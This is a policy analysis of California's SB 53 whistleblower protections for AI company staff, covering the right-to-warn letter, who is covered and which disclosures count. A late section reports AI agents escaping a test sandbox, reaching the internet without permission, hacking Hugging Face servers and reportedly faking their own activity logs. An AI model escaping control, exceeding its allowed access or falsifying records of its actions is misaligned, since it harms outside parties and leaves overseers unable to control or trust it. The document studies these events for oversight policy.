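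Achiam also warned that leaks from frontier laboratories could be "outright dangerous". A detailed test report might show readers how to misuse a model, and technical secrets could help competitors or hostile governments. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* sensibly separates general information about risks, which developers can publish without harming security, from specific vulnerabilities, which the people who find them should first report to those who can fix them. The fourth principle's rule against unnecessary disclosure is consistent with this, but it relies on employees to judge what is safe to reveal.

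Platformer also complained that the group made few specific allegations. The only one Kokotajlo made in The New York Times's coverage was that some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine without proper testing, which Microsoft denied at the time. Platformer acknowledged that confidentiality may explain the lack of detail. But outsiders then can't tell whether people are unable to share their evidence or have little of it. The independent organisation in the second principle would help, because it could examine the details in private.

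### From the letter to legislation

Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor who had represented the Facebook whistleblower Frances Haugen, offered the campaign free legal help. Later in June 2024 he told Gazetteer SF that he was representing 15 former OpenAI employees and considering litigation and legislation. In April 2025 he asked the court in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI to hear from 12 former employees (Goldman, 2025, *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk’s lawsuit*). That filing was about OpenAI's nonprofit mission rather than a right to warn.

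On 17 September 2024, Saunders testified before a Senate subcommittee chaired by Richard Blumenthal. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of AI* (2024) lists the other witnesses as Helen Toner, Margaret Mitchell and David Evan Harris. In *Written Testimony of William Saunders* (2024), he asked for a clear point of contact for AI company insiders, legal protection for whistleblowers, mandatory outside testing of AI systems and an independent oversight body. He attached the letter as an appendix, but he was now asking the government to act. He told senators he had lost faith that OpenAI would make responsible decisions on its own.

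Saunders also showed that a former employee can describe a security problem without explaining how to exploit it. He testified that there were long periods when he and hundreds of other engineers could have bypassed OpenAI's access controls and stolen its most advanced systems, including GPT-4.

California's working group cited the letter in the whistleblower section of its June 2025 report, which gave legislators options rather than recommending a particular law. The group said that covering contractors could improve accountability but might require companies to create extra reporting channels. It also observed, much as the signatories had, that many existing laws protect only reports of legal violations, and suggested that legislators consider covering a broader range of risks, perhaps by protecting reports made in good faith.

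The group said much less about the rest of the letter. It deliberately left out enforcement and non-disclosure agreements. It gave a company's board and a designated government body as examples of who might receive reports, but did not discuss whether staff should be able to take confidential information to the public.

Bullock and Arnold had objected that the draft seemed to protect reports of lawful dangers only when a company had broken its own policies, which would give companies a reason to adopt weaker policies. They also asked the group to mention section 1102.5 and suggested a secure government hotline or office for AI whistleblowers. The final whistleblower section still used a breach of company policy as its example, and it included neither section 1102.5 nor the hotline.

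The letter probably strengthened the case for protections that State Senator Scott Wiener was already pursuing. SB 1047 had already included whistleblower provisions, and SB 53 had them by April 2025, when Bullock and Arnold cited it as an example, two months before the final report. The findings of *California SB 53* (2025) do refer to the report, and the analysis in the California Assembly's *SB 53* presents the bill as an attempt to carry out the group's recommendations. The letter also helped build support in Congress for the proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act.

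### Whether any company has adopted the principles

No frontier AI company appears to have adopted all four principles. Companies have made the most progress on the first. Anthropic followed OpenAI in removing non-disparagement clauses from its standard agreements. AIWI reports that in the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, Anthropic scored 10 out of 10 for stating explicitly that secrecy and non-disparagement agreements can't block safety-related whistleblowing. OpenAI and Google scored 7, and Meta and xAI scored 0.

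A later campaign made a more modest request, asking companies to publish their whistleblowing policies. When Whistleblower-Netzwerk (2025) announced the campaign in July 2025, only OpenAI had done so. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* reports that one company responded with a cease-and-desist letter. According to AIWI, Anthropic later published its policy, while Google DeepMind, xAI, Meta and Mistral had at that point released theirs only in fragments or not at all. Publication lets outsiders assess a reporting channel, but it doesn't create the independent reporting route that the second principle calls for.

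Companies have moved least on public disclosure. OpenAI still treats leaking to the media as misconduct. In autumn 2026, it dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, over outside contacts. They dispute OpenAI's claim that they mishandled sensitive information and said they never shared confidential information outside the company. Koch (2026) reports in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* that Balesni also said he was told OpenAI no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. Koch founded AIWI and campaigns for stronger whistleblower protection.

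Firing the researchers for their conversations went against the third principle if their account is right and the conversations concerned risk. If OpenAI's account is right, the fourth principle might still have protected them, but only if they were raising a concern about risk and had no adequate anonymous process to use first.

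## Who is protected under SB 53

The right-to-warn letter asked companies to protect every current and former employee, but SB 53 gives its most important new protection, the right to report a danger even when no law has been broken, to a much smaller group. Legislators defined that group on 5 September 2025, eight days before the bill's final vote, and their wording leaves many people at AI companies unsure whether it covers them.

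### Two levels of protection

SB 53 calls the smaller group "covered employees". The statutory text on FindLaw defines a covered employee as "an employee responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". The term "critical safety incident" covers four kinds of event, including a loss of control over a model that causes injury.

Other employees are protected only by section 1102.5, the general rule on reports of legal violations. Under section 1107.1(j), also on FindLaw, that rule covers reports of breaches of both SB 53's whistleblower chapter and its transparency chapter. A recruiter would therefore be protected if she reported that managers had demoted a researcher for making a protected report, but not if she reported the danger the researcher had described, unless it also involved a violation of law.

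When a company has broken the law, covered employees and other employees are in much the same position, because both can use section 1102.5. LawAI points out that someone whose whole job is preparing a developer's transparency reports isn't a covered employee unless she is also responsible for the risk of incidents, even though she may be the first to know that a report is false. She has to rely on section 1102.5.

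Section 1102.5 also protects employees whose family members make reports under it, but section 1107.1 has no equivalent. If a researcher reports a danger that breaks no law and the company dismisses her husband, who works in sales, neither section clearly protects him. LawAI thinks this gap could strongly discourage reports in the Bay Area, where both spouses often work in AI.

### How wide the definition is

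SB 53 seems to protect people before harm happens, although some critics read it as protecting them mainly afterward. The San Francisco Public Press classes employees as "not protected" before harm occurs, and Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* objects that concerns shouldn't have to end in such dramatic events to deserve protection. But the whistleblower chapter uses critical safety incidents to identify people by their jobs, and a person can be responsible for the risk of an incident that never happens. What they may report is a separate test, which depends on danger rather than past harm.

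It is much less clear which jobs count. LawAI describes a broad reading under which the definition could include a large share of a company's staff. Unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, is a critical safety incident if it leads to death, injury or loss of property, and anyone who works on information security is in some sense responsible for addressing that risk. On a narrow reading, the definition includes only the safety team, or only the members of that team who deal with catastrophic risk. LawAI thinks it probably covers most employees whose work relates to AI safety, but a court may have to decide.

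The bill's history could give an employer some support for the narrow reading. An early draft required only that contractors and advisers be "involved with" assessing, managing or addressing the risk, but the final text uses "responsible for". A company could argue that an engineer who sometimes helps with a safety test is involved in the work but not responsible for it. The engineer could reply that courts often read whistleblower laws generously and that "addressing" a risk is a broad term.

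Companies also have some influence over who qualifies, because they assign duties and write job descriptions. A developer's notice of these rights may show whom it considers covered. The developer can write to each covered employee every year and obtain an acknowledgement, and the letter would be good evidence for the employee in a later dispute. But it may instead post a notice in the workplace, and employees can't tell from that whether the company considers them covered.

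### How the group shrank

SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have protected almost everyone who worked on AI development. SB 53 was similarly broad at first. The dates below come from LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025), which records each amendment.

| Version | People it would have protected |
|---|---|
| SB 1047, vetoed September 2024 | Employees, contractors, advisers and board members |
| SB 53, 27 February 2025 | All employees, corporate officers, and contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on risk |
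| SB 53, 8 July 2025 | Employees and contractors, with a separate rule against silencing outside safety organisations |
| SB 53, 2 September 2025 | Employees and contractors |
| SB 53, 5 September 2025 and as signed | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents |

The February draft, reproduced in the California Legislature's *California Senate Bill SB53* (2025), covered ordinary employees regardless of their job. Its contractor provisions were broad but clumsy. They referred to "covered models" without defining the term, apparently because it came from SB 1047, and they defined a contractor as a firm together with certain managers. A freelancer who tested models alone might not have fit that definition.

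According to an April analysis for the California Senate Judiciary Committee, SB 53's protections were meant to help the people closest to the technology raise concerns, because most government bodies lacked the expertise to evaluate AI models. This reasoning applies to the engineers who build a model as much as to the safety staff who test it.

The July version of the bill gave outside organisations the most protection. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, developers could not have used contracts to stop firms that assessed catastrophic risk, or those firms' employees, from reporting to the Attorney General, a federal authority or the developer itself. Developers would also have had to publish any limits they placed on an outside assessor's freedom to speak to officials or the public. As the committee summarised it, the contract rule did not forbid retaliation,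 so a developer could apparently still have responded to a report by hiring a different assessor next time.

A California Legislature analysis of the bill's 2 September text described protection for "employees and contractors". Amendments on 5 September removed contractors and, according to the San Francisco Public Press, limited protection to employees with safety duties. The final law also does not prohibit silencing outside assessors.

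Legislators had little time to examine these changes. The Assembly's Judiciary Committee was responsible for the whistleblower section, but it had already approved the bill on 1 July, and LegiScan lists no later hearing by that committee. The bill went back only to the privacy committee, which approved it on 11 September. The Assembly passed it the next day by 59 votes to 7, and the Senate agreed to the amendments on 13 September by 29 to 8.

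The written summaries may have made the narrowing easy to miss. The floor analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed "removal of contractors from whistleblower protections" among 13 recent changes, but not the new limit on which employees were protected. Its summary of the bill still described a ban on retaliating against "an employee". Wiener's statement in the same document mentioned "covered" employees without defining the term. The committee's longer analysis for the 11 September hearing gave the full definition.

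Nobody has publicly taken responsibility for the changes. Soon after the bill passed, Wiener told the San Francisco Public Press that he could not recall the details of the late amendments. His staff acknowledged that he had talked with TechNet, a technology trade group, and said Anthropic had provided "technical assistance". Neither fact shows who asked for the whistleblower changes.

### The arguments over narrowing

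Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, an advocacy group that co-sponsored SB 53, gave the fullest defence of limiting protection to the smaller group. He told the San Francisco Public Press that if too many people had these protections, more would use them unfairly against companies. Encode also took seriously the laboratories' wish to protect trade secrets and avoid being "dragged in public or in private" by whistleblowers.

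Section 1107.1 protects reports only to officials and to certain people inside the company, so the worry about public embarrassment has little basis in the law. SB 53 also exempts whistleblower reports to the Attorney General from California's public records law, as the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted, and directs officials to consider trade secrets before passing reports on. Officials could still leak or mishandle information, but a contractor's report to the Attorney General is no more likely to leak than an employee's.

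Gandhi's point about numbers is stronger, because unfounded reports could take up a small state office's time. *Some Thoughts on SB 53*, the AI Whistleblower Initiative's comment on an early draft, estimated that only hundreds or low thousands of people would ever be in a position to make such reports, but it gave no method for the estimate. LawAI sees a related advantage in the narrower rule, because people responsible for handling serious incidents are likely to make better-informed reports.

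Three business groups, the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, objected to any special rule for AI. In a joint letter, they argued that existing law already protected AI employees and set a clear standard by tying protection to illegal acts. They said a different standard for one industry would cause confusion because researchers often disagree about what is risky. They were still making this argument after the September amendments narrowed the group of protected employees.

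The groups' letter gave weak examples of existing protection. Section 6310 of the Labor Code covers unsafe working conditions, but a model that could help someone build a weapon endangers people far outside the workplace. The letter also said that the federal Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects reports of dangers to public health, but that act mainly covers fraud, particularly against shareholders. The groups were right that a rule protecting only reports of illegal conduct is more predictable, but such a rule leaves out the legal but dangerous conduct that SB 53 was supposed to cover.

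The main argument against excluding contractors is that they have much of the relevant knowledge. LawAI reports that frontier companies frequently use contractors for safety evaluations and for red-teaming, which means deliberately attacking a model to find its weaknesses. Some contractors stay for long periods and even hold management roles. Excluding them makes protection depend on how a company hires its testers, which has little to do with what the testers know.

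Outside evaluators pose a similar problem. In *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI — but asks a lot in return*, Ganz and Koch argue that they are best placed to oversee models because they do not share the developers' incentives. That may be too generous, since evaluators need a developer's cooperation to see unreleased models and may not want to lose it, but this dependence makes legal protection more useful. Ganz and Koch warn that non-disclosure agreements can stop evaluators from taking a concern to a regulator, or even to the developer's own board.

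Some whistleblower laws in other industries cover more people than SB 53 does. The San Francisco Public Press found that federal laws for aviation, motor vehicles and railways all protect contractors as well as employees. California's health care whistleblower law also covers patients. The Signals Network and Oakland Privacy, which had both supported early drafts of SB 53, criticised the final version for protecting too few people.

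Concerns about confidentiality and poorly supported reports could justify careful rules on how people report and what they disclose, but they are a much weaker reason to exclude a contractor who ran the same test as a covered employee.

### Six people who know about the same danger

In the earlier example, managers decide to release a model even though it can give expert help with a biological weapon. The release breaks no law, and the company's own safety framework allows it. Six people know the model can do this and are thinking of telling the Attorney General.

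A **security engineer** who protects the model's weights has a reasonable claim to be covered, because theft of the weights could lead to a critical safety incident. Her claim is weaker if she only looks after office laptops. It shouldn't matter that her report has nothing to do with computer security. Under Section 1107.1, she must be a covered employee and have reasonable cause to believe what she reports, but the danger doesn't have to fall within her own duties.

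An **alignment researcher**, who works on making models behave as their developers intend, is probably covered if he tests models for deception or attempts to escape control, because he is assessing the kinds of risk that the definition describes. His coverage is less certain if he does theoretical work on systems that don't exist yet, because the company could say he is responsible for research, not for the risk of any actual incident.

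The **policy analyst** is a harder case. If she helps write the safety framework and decides which test results should delay a release, she can argue that she manages risk. If she drafts responses to proposed legislation, she is almost certainly outside the definition, even though she may understand the danger well, and would then have no protection for this report. She would be protected if she reported that the company had misled the public about the test, because a materially false statement about catastrophic risk violates SB 53.

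A contracted red-teamer appears to be excluded, since the privacy committee gave red-teamers as an example of unprotected third parties. But a company's label does not decide whether someone is legally a contractor. Section 2775 of the Labor Code, reproduced in Littler's *AB 2257 in "Legislative Format"* (2020), presumes that a paid worker is an employee for the purposes of the whole code, which now includes SB 53's whistleblower chapter. The presumption holds unless the company proves that the worker is free from its control, does work outside its usual business, and has an independent trade in that kind of work.

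According to the California Labor and Workforce Development Agency's *Frequently Asked Questions on AB 5*, the first condition requires that the worker be free from control both under the contract and in practice. A red-teamer who works full-time under a developer's managers would not meet this condition. The company could also find it hard to prove that testing its own models falls outside its usual business. LawAI, like Ganz and Koch, thinks some contractors could argue that they are covered. But the law exempts some professional services and contracts between businesses from the three-part test, and a worker hired through an agency may be the agency's employee instead. A red-teamer may not find out which rule applies until after she has reported a danger and lost her work.

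The **outside evaluator** works for an independent testing organisation. She could argue that she fits the literal definition, which refers to "an employee" responsible for certain risks but does not say whose employee, because assessing those risks is her job. A court would probably reject this, because the committee said that third parties are not protected and the July rule written for people like her was removed. The developer could therefore enforce its non-disclosure agreement or end the contract. According to LawAI, SB 53 doesn't protect evaluators even when they take part in a government investigation.

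The evaluator could use the public reporting system that SB 53 requires California's Office of Emergency Services to set up. But the system is for reports of critical safety incidents, and an alarming test result is not yet an incident. The office can also choose not to review reports from the public. Using the system would not protect her from the developer.

The **former employee** left the safety team last month. The company can no longer fire her, but it could sue her, shut her out of share sales or warn other employers about her. SB 53 may not protect her because she no longer has safety responsibilities, the same problem that arises with cancelled equity. She might cite *Robinson v. Shell Oil* (1997), in which the US Supreme Court read "employees" in a federal ban on retaliation to include former employees. Shell had fired a man who then complained of discrimination, and he said the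 company gave him a bad reference in retaliation. The decision doesn't bind California courts interpreting a state law, and SB 53's definition depends more on a person's current duties than the federal one does.

The date she signed her exit agreement could also matter. If she signed on her last day, while she was still a covered employee, SB 53 prohibited any term that would stop her from making a protected report. If she signed a week later, the company could argue that the ban no longer applied to her. OpenAI's old rules gave departing staff up to 60 days to sign, so this gap could affect real agreements.

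Section 1102.5 forbids an employer to punish someone for a protected report made in a previous job, but section 1107.1 has no such rule. If she had told the Attorney General about the biological danger before leaving, a new employer might be able to dismiss her for that report, because it concerned a lawful release. New York's general law, by contrast, expressly includes former employees and many independent contractors.

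### The letter's signatories in their old jobs

Seven people signed the letter by name. SB 53 would have covered them in their earlier jobs only if their employers were frontier developers. Outside estimates put the computing used to train GPT-4 at about a fifth of the law's threshold, so OpenAI might not have been a frontier developer for much of the time that the signatories from OpenAI worked there. The rest of the comparison assumes that all the signatories' employers met the threshold.

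William Saunders, who resigned from OpenAI's Superalignment team in February 2024, would have had the best claim to protection. The team worked on controlling future superintelligent systems, so a company that favoured the narrow reading could argue that it was not responsible for incidents involving current ones. That position would be awkward to defend, because it would exclude some of the people the company employed to prevent a loss of control.

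Jacob Hilton, Carroll Wainwright and Daniel Ziegler had all worked on training language models with human feedback, which OpenAI used to make models more helpful and reduce harmful behaviour. On the broad reading, their work addressed risk, though it was less directly related to critical safety incidents than Saunders's work. On the narrow reading, a court could treat much of it as ordinary product development.

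Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher at OpenAI, would have been in a similar position to the policy analyst. His claim would have depended on whether he was responsible for assessing risks from OpenAI's own models or studied more generally how companies and governments should handle advanced AI. He risked his equity to stay free to criticise the company, but he might not have qualified for SB 53's main protection.

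Ramana Kumar and Neel Nanda did safety research at Google DeepMind, so their duties would probably have fitted the broad reading. But LawAI notes that California's Labor Code covers only employees whose contracts fall under California law, and Google DeepMind is based in London. If English law governed their contracts, SB 53 would not have protected them. Nanda might have had a better claim in his earlier job at Anthropic, a San Francisco company, where he studied the internal workings of language models.

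All the named signatories except Nanda had left these companies before the letter appeared, so their safest claims under SB 53 would have been for reports they made before resigning.

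## Which disclosures SB 53 protects

Section 1107.1 protects covered employees who report a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk, even if no one has broken the law. It also protects those who report that the company has violated SB 53's transparency chapter, for example by misleading the public about a model's dangers. In either case, the employee must have reasonable cause to believe what she reports.

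### What counts as a catastrophic risk

Counsel Stack's *California § 1107* (2025) reproduces the definition. It requires a "foreseeable and material" risk that the developer's building, storage, use or release of a foundation model will contribute materially to a disaster of a certain size and kind.

The disaster must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. Deaths and serious injuries count together, so 30 deaths and 21 serious injuries would be enough. An earlier version of the bill, from July 2025, set the threshold at more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

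Under the statute, a fall in the value of shares does not count as property damage towards the $1 billion. If a model's attack did $200 million of damage to a company's equipment and cut the value of its shares by $5 billion, only the $200 million would count. The San Francisco Public Press mistakenly describes this rule as a limit on what a whistleblower could sue to recover.

All the harm must come from a single incident, a term the act does not define. LawAI points out that a model could create a risk of hundreds of deaths through separate channels and at different times without meeting this condition. If ten unconnected people learned from a model how to make a nerve agent and each killed ten others, a court might see ten incidents, all below the threshold. An employee could argue that releasing the model was the single incident, but the wording ties the incident to what the model does.

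The model must also do one of three things:

- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- without meaningful human oversight, carry out a cyberattack or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

A terrorist's deliberate use of a model to build a weapon therefore counts, but most other crimes that people commit with a model do not. If a gang directs a model step by step to disable a hospital's computers, the attack falls outside the definition under LawAI's reading, however many patients die. The result is less clear if the gang gives the model a general aim and lets it choose the targets, because lawyers could dispute whether the gang's oversight was "meaningful".

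The definition in the whistleblower chapter refers to foundation models, while the one in the transparency chapter refers only to frontier models, which exceed the computing threshold. A covered employee at a frontier developer can therefore report a danger from one of the company's smaller models.

### What the definition leaves out

A risk does not count if it comes from information that people can already find in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model. This excludes the risk from a model that repeats a chemistry textbook. A model that gathers steps from a hundred scientific papers, corrects the mistakes and answers follow-up questions is a harder case, because each fact may be public while the working instructions are not. If testers got much further with the model than with a search engine, an engineer would have good evidence that the exclusion does not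 apply.

The definition also leaves out harm that a model causes in combination with other software, unless the model materially contributed to it. This exclusion adds little, because the rest of the definition already requires a material contribution.

The exclusion for "lawful activity of the federal government" is more controversial. Tech Policy Press draws a comparison with the atomic bomb tests in Nevada, which were lawful but damaged people's health. The San Francisco Public Press notes that legislators added the exclusion in September 2025, soon after the Defense Department announced partnerships with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. It warns that employees would have no protection if they raised concerns about a federal agency accidentally killing people with an out-of-control system. This warning is probably right if the risk comes from the agency's own lawful use of the model.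 If the same model could also escape from the developer's servers, that risk should still count.

Federal contracts could narrow the protection further. According to the text in AGORA, SB 53 does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with a frontier developer's federal contract. A secrecy term in a military contract might therefore override an employee's right to report.

SB 53 protects a warning about a catastrophic risk only if the risk also creates a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety. A model that could steal $2 billion from bank accounts poses a catastrophic risk, but it does not obviously endanger anyone's health or safety. A model that could shut down a power grid is an easier case, because long power cuts can kill people. The word "specific" probably excludes a general warning that AI is becoming too powerful, so an employee would be safer naming the model,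 the test result or the missing safeguard. The danger must also come from her own employer's activities, so a warning about a competitor's laboratory would not qualify.

### Violations an employee can report

When a company breaks the transparency chapter, nobody has to be in danger for an employee to report it. A missing document is enough. At any frontier developer, a covered employee could report that the company:

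- made a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models, or about how it manages that risk;
- failed to tell the state about a critical safety incident;
- released a new frontier model without a transparency report, or left required information out of it;
- removed information from a published document without a permitted reason, such as protecting trade secrets or public safety.

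At a large frontier developer, she could also report that the company:

- failed to publish a safety framework, or did not follow the one it published;
- changed the framework materially without publishing the new version and the reason within 30 days;
- misled people about whether it was following the framework;
- left its risk assessments, their results or the role of outside evaluators out of a transparency report;
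- failed to send the state summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from its own internal use of its models.

Employees outside the covered group can report the same violations under section 1102.5. LawAI considers this a major advance because employees can now correct what their company says about its safety framework, although only by reporting to the authorities or internally.

How useful a report about the framework is depends heavily on what the company wrote. SB 53 requires the framework to describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including how it protects unreleased model weights and how it manages the risk that a model will get around oversight during internal use, but the company chooses most of the commitments. An employee can easily check whether the company kept a promise to delay release if a model passes a certain test, but she will struggle to show that managers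 broke a promise to take "appropriate" precautions.

In early 2026, a watchdog group alleged that OpenAI had violated SB 53 with its model GPT-5.3-Codex, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI replied that it was complying with the law and that a statement in the model's safety report was meant to clarify ambiguous language in its Preparedness Framework. An employee who had raised the same concern would not have needed to prove that OpenAI had violated the law. If the framework was ambiguous, she could probably have shown that her reading was reasonable, and she might have known things about the release that outsiders did not.

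A company does not break the rule against false statements if it made the statement in good faith and the statement was reasonable in the circumstances. Suppose a manager tells an executive that a model passed its safety tests, and the executive repeats this publicly, but an engineer knows that the model failed. The company may have a defence, but the engineer could still have reasonable cause to believe that it broke the law, particularly if she does not know what the manager said.

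Companies can withhold some important information about risks without breaking any rule. Ganz and Koch point out that companies must report on their assessments of catastrophic risk but need not disclose the specifics of any risk. SB 53 also does not require them to update an assessment when they discover a new danger after release. Unless the company's own framework requires more, an employee who learns of such a danger has no violation to report and must rely on the protection for reports of danger, which only covered employees have.

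### How sure an employee must be

An employee needs evidence that would lead a reasonable person to believe that the company's activities pose the kind of danger SB 53 describes, but she does not have to show that a disaster will happen. Test results, activity logs or a similar failure at another company could help. A sincere fear without evidence would not be enough, although using the anonymous internal channel requires only good faith.

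The table compares four engineers who each expect their employer's model to help someone carry out a chemical or biological attack. None of the attacks would cause $1 billion in damage, and only the third engineer expects serious injuries as well as deaths.

| Engineer's estimate | Average number of deaths | Chance of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% chance of an attack that kills 5,000 people | 50 | 1% | Depends on whether 1% is high enough |
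| Certain attack that kills exactly 40 | 40 | 0% | Not protected |
| Certain attack that kills 40 and seriously injures 15 | 40 | 100% | Protected |
| Certain attack with a 75% chance of 30 deaths and a 25% chance of 70 | 40 | 25% | Better claim than the first engineer |

The second engineer is certain that 40 people will die, but he has no protection for reporting this danger. LawAI makes the same criticism using a risk of 49 deaths. But engineers can rarely predict a death toll so exactly. The fourth engineer also expects 40 deaths on average, but he sees a one-in-four chance of 70, which is a risk he can report. Someone whose best estimate is just under the threshold should therefore describe the range of outcomes she considers plausible.

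The first engineer's position is uncertain because SB 53 sets no percentage for a "material" risk or a "substantial" danger, and no period over which to measure the chance. A 1% chance each year adds up to almost 10% over ten years, so the same evidence can look trivial or serious depending on how long the engineer expects the company to keep using the model.

SB 53 does not specify whether a very severe but unlikely harm counts as a substantial danger. In negligence cases, American courts often weigh both the likelihood of harm and its severity. A court that did the same here would probably take a 1% chance of 5,000 deaths seriously, and the act instructs courts to interpret it liberally. Another court might decide that a 1% chance is too remote to be a substantial danger. LawAI worries that this uncertainty will discourage people from reporting, since AI risks are new and nobody can calculate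 them precisely.

SB 53 requires a reasonable belief rather than proof, so Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy overstated the test when she told the San Francisco Public Press that a whistleblower would need "a crystal ball" and would have to be confident of proving that the harm would reach the threshold. But an employee may have to defend her belief in court after losing her job, and she can't know beforehand how a judge will treat a probability that even experts dispute.

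### Whether the harm must already have happened

The San Francisco Public Press interprets SB 53 as mostly protecting reports of harm that has already happened, because it takes critical safety incidents to be the problems employees may report. The whistleblower chapter defines four kinds of critical safety incident, most of which involve actual harm.

| Critical safety incident | Harm that must have occurred |
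|---|---|
| Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, changes them or takes them | Death, bodily injury, or damage to or loss of property |
| A catastrophic risk becomes reality | Harm resulting from that risk |
| The developer loses control of a model | Death or bodily injury |
| A model deceives its developer to undermine the developer's controls or monitoring | None, but the deception must show a materially increased catastrophic risk |

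The deception must also occur outside a test designed to provoke it.

But these incidents only determine who is covered, and the danger an employee reports need not have caused harm yet. When the Public Press asked Scott Wiener in November 2025 whether SB 53 protected people who spoke up before harm occurred, he answered, "I think it would be before or after," and the law's text supports that reading.

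The Public Press comes closer to a real problem when it notes that advance warnings must concern a catastrophe. Suppose an engineer is responsible for preventing a loss of control that could injure three people. Her job makes her a covered employee, because even one injury would make the loss of control a critical safety incident. But three injuries are far below the catastrophic threshold, so the protection for reports of danger wouldn't cover her warning. To be protected, she would need to find a violation of law.

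Past harm also matters when an employee reports that the company failed to tell the state about an incident. LawAI concludes that the law will usually protect such a report only after someone has been hurt, except in cases of deception. The transparency chapter slightly narrows the company's duty to report further, because its definition of an incident leaves out thefts of model weights that damage only property. A security engineer might therefore be a covered employee because of a kind of theft that her company never has to report.

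### An employee who foresaw the Hugging Face attack

OpenAI had several warnings before its models hacked Hugging Face in July 2026. According to OpenAI's technical report, some of its agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) had reached the internet without permission by 26 May, and an internal team noticed such access around that time. On 27 June, a security tool detected suspicious activity during a hacking test, but on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July, the company discovered that agents had taken control of a software service in its research network. It disconnected the service, fixed some weaknesses and resumed testing on 7 July.

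Agents were back on the internet the next day. They then ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

Suppose a covered employee had written to the Attorney General on 6 July to warn that the agents would probably escape and attack another company if testing resumed. Sayidali and colleagues raise a similar hypothetical and think it unclear whether current law would protect the employee.

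Her warning would fit much of the definition of catastrophic risk. The earlier events made an escape foreseeable, and she was predicting a cyberattack that no human had directed, by models evading their developer's control. It would not matter that the models were still in testing, because the definition has no exclusion for evaluations. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that SB 53 expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but that exclusion applies only to critical safety incidents of the deception type, and only if the evaluation is designed to provoke deception.

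The size of the predicted harm would be the main obstacle. If she had predicted exactly what happened, she would have described a serious intrusion that injured nobody and caused far less than $1 billion in damage. She would have had a stronger claim to protection if she had also explained, with evidence, why the agents might reach a hospital or a power company next, even though that did not happen.

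She might have had a stronger claim to protection if she had reported a violation, though probably not if the violation was a failure to report an incident. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, compared the Hugging Face attack with the four kinds of critical safety incident and found that only deception might apply. They thought that the models had arguably deceived OpenAI and that the company had designed the test to measure hacking, not to provoke deception. But they doubted that the attack demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk.

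Evidence of deception has since become stronger. METR reported in late August that the agents had faked parts of their own activity logs, according to Mission Local. The state had announced on 10 August, before METR's report, that it did not consider the attack reportable. The Governor's Office of Emergency Services later told Mission Local that SB 53 was not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable.

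The employee's best argument would probably have concerned OpenAI's safety framework. If the framework promised controls on internal testing that managers had not put in place, she could have reported the broken promise without having to predict any deaths. She could also have reported a public claim that the tests were securely isolated, if she knew agents had been getting onto the internet since May. OpenAI might have answered that whoever made the claim reasonably believed it, since its report says that leaders responsible for detecting incidents did not yet understand how significant the agents' communication was.

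Outsiders still can't judge how strong either argument would have been. METR and its partner Redwood Research agreed not to examine whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well the company had investigated the incident. Attorney General Rob Bonta has announced an investigation, and an employee who knew what managers had promised and what they had done could be very useful to it.

### Too high a bar or too vague a test

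Critics think SB 53 sets the bar for reporting danger too high. Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* calls the bar "prohibitively high", and LawAI says a threshold of more than 50 deaths has no precedent in comparable whistleblower laws. New York's general whistleblower law, for instance, can cover a danger to a single person. Tech Policy Press expects companies to use words such as "foreseeable" and "material" to make lawsuits long and expensive.

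The business groups that opposed SB 53 had nearly the opposite worry, that a test based on danger would be less clear than one based on illegality. Under a danger-based test, a company might have to keep an employee who had told officials that a product was deadly, even if most of her colleagues thought it safe.

The reasonable cause requirement partly addresses this objection. A court would look at the employee's evidence instead of accepting her opinion, and two competent researchers can reasonably reach different conclusions from the same test results. But the groups are right that it is hard to predict how a court would apply the legal standard, for example to a 1% risk.

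The high threshold makes this problem worse because employees must estimate how many people a new kind of accident would kill. An engineer may have excellent evidence that a model's safeguards don't work but little idea whether the result would be 5 deaths or 500. She would not need to estimate the number if SB 53 covered any substantial danger of death or serious injury. Companies would dislike such a rule because it would protect many more reports, but courts would have one less speculative question to decide. Legislators could also keep the threshold and ask a state agency to publish examples of risks that qualify.

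State safety standards might also help. In November 2026, the Governor of California published recommendations that would have the state set baseline standards for AI companies. If those standards became law, an employee who saw her company ignore one could report the violation under section 1102.5 without having to estimate how many people could die. Some people who work on AI safety see no urgent need to change the whistleblower rules themselves. Moses, for example, thinks SB 53's protections are already relatively good and considers improving them a low priority.

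### Risks from the letter that fall outside

The right-to-warn letter named risks ranging from deeper inequality to manipulation and misinformation to loss of control of autonomous AI systems, potentially leading to human extinction. SB 53's protection for reports of danger would not cover an employee who warned that AI would worsen inequality, because inequality grows gradually, not in a single incident, and involves none of the conduct the law lists.

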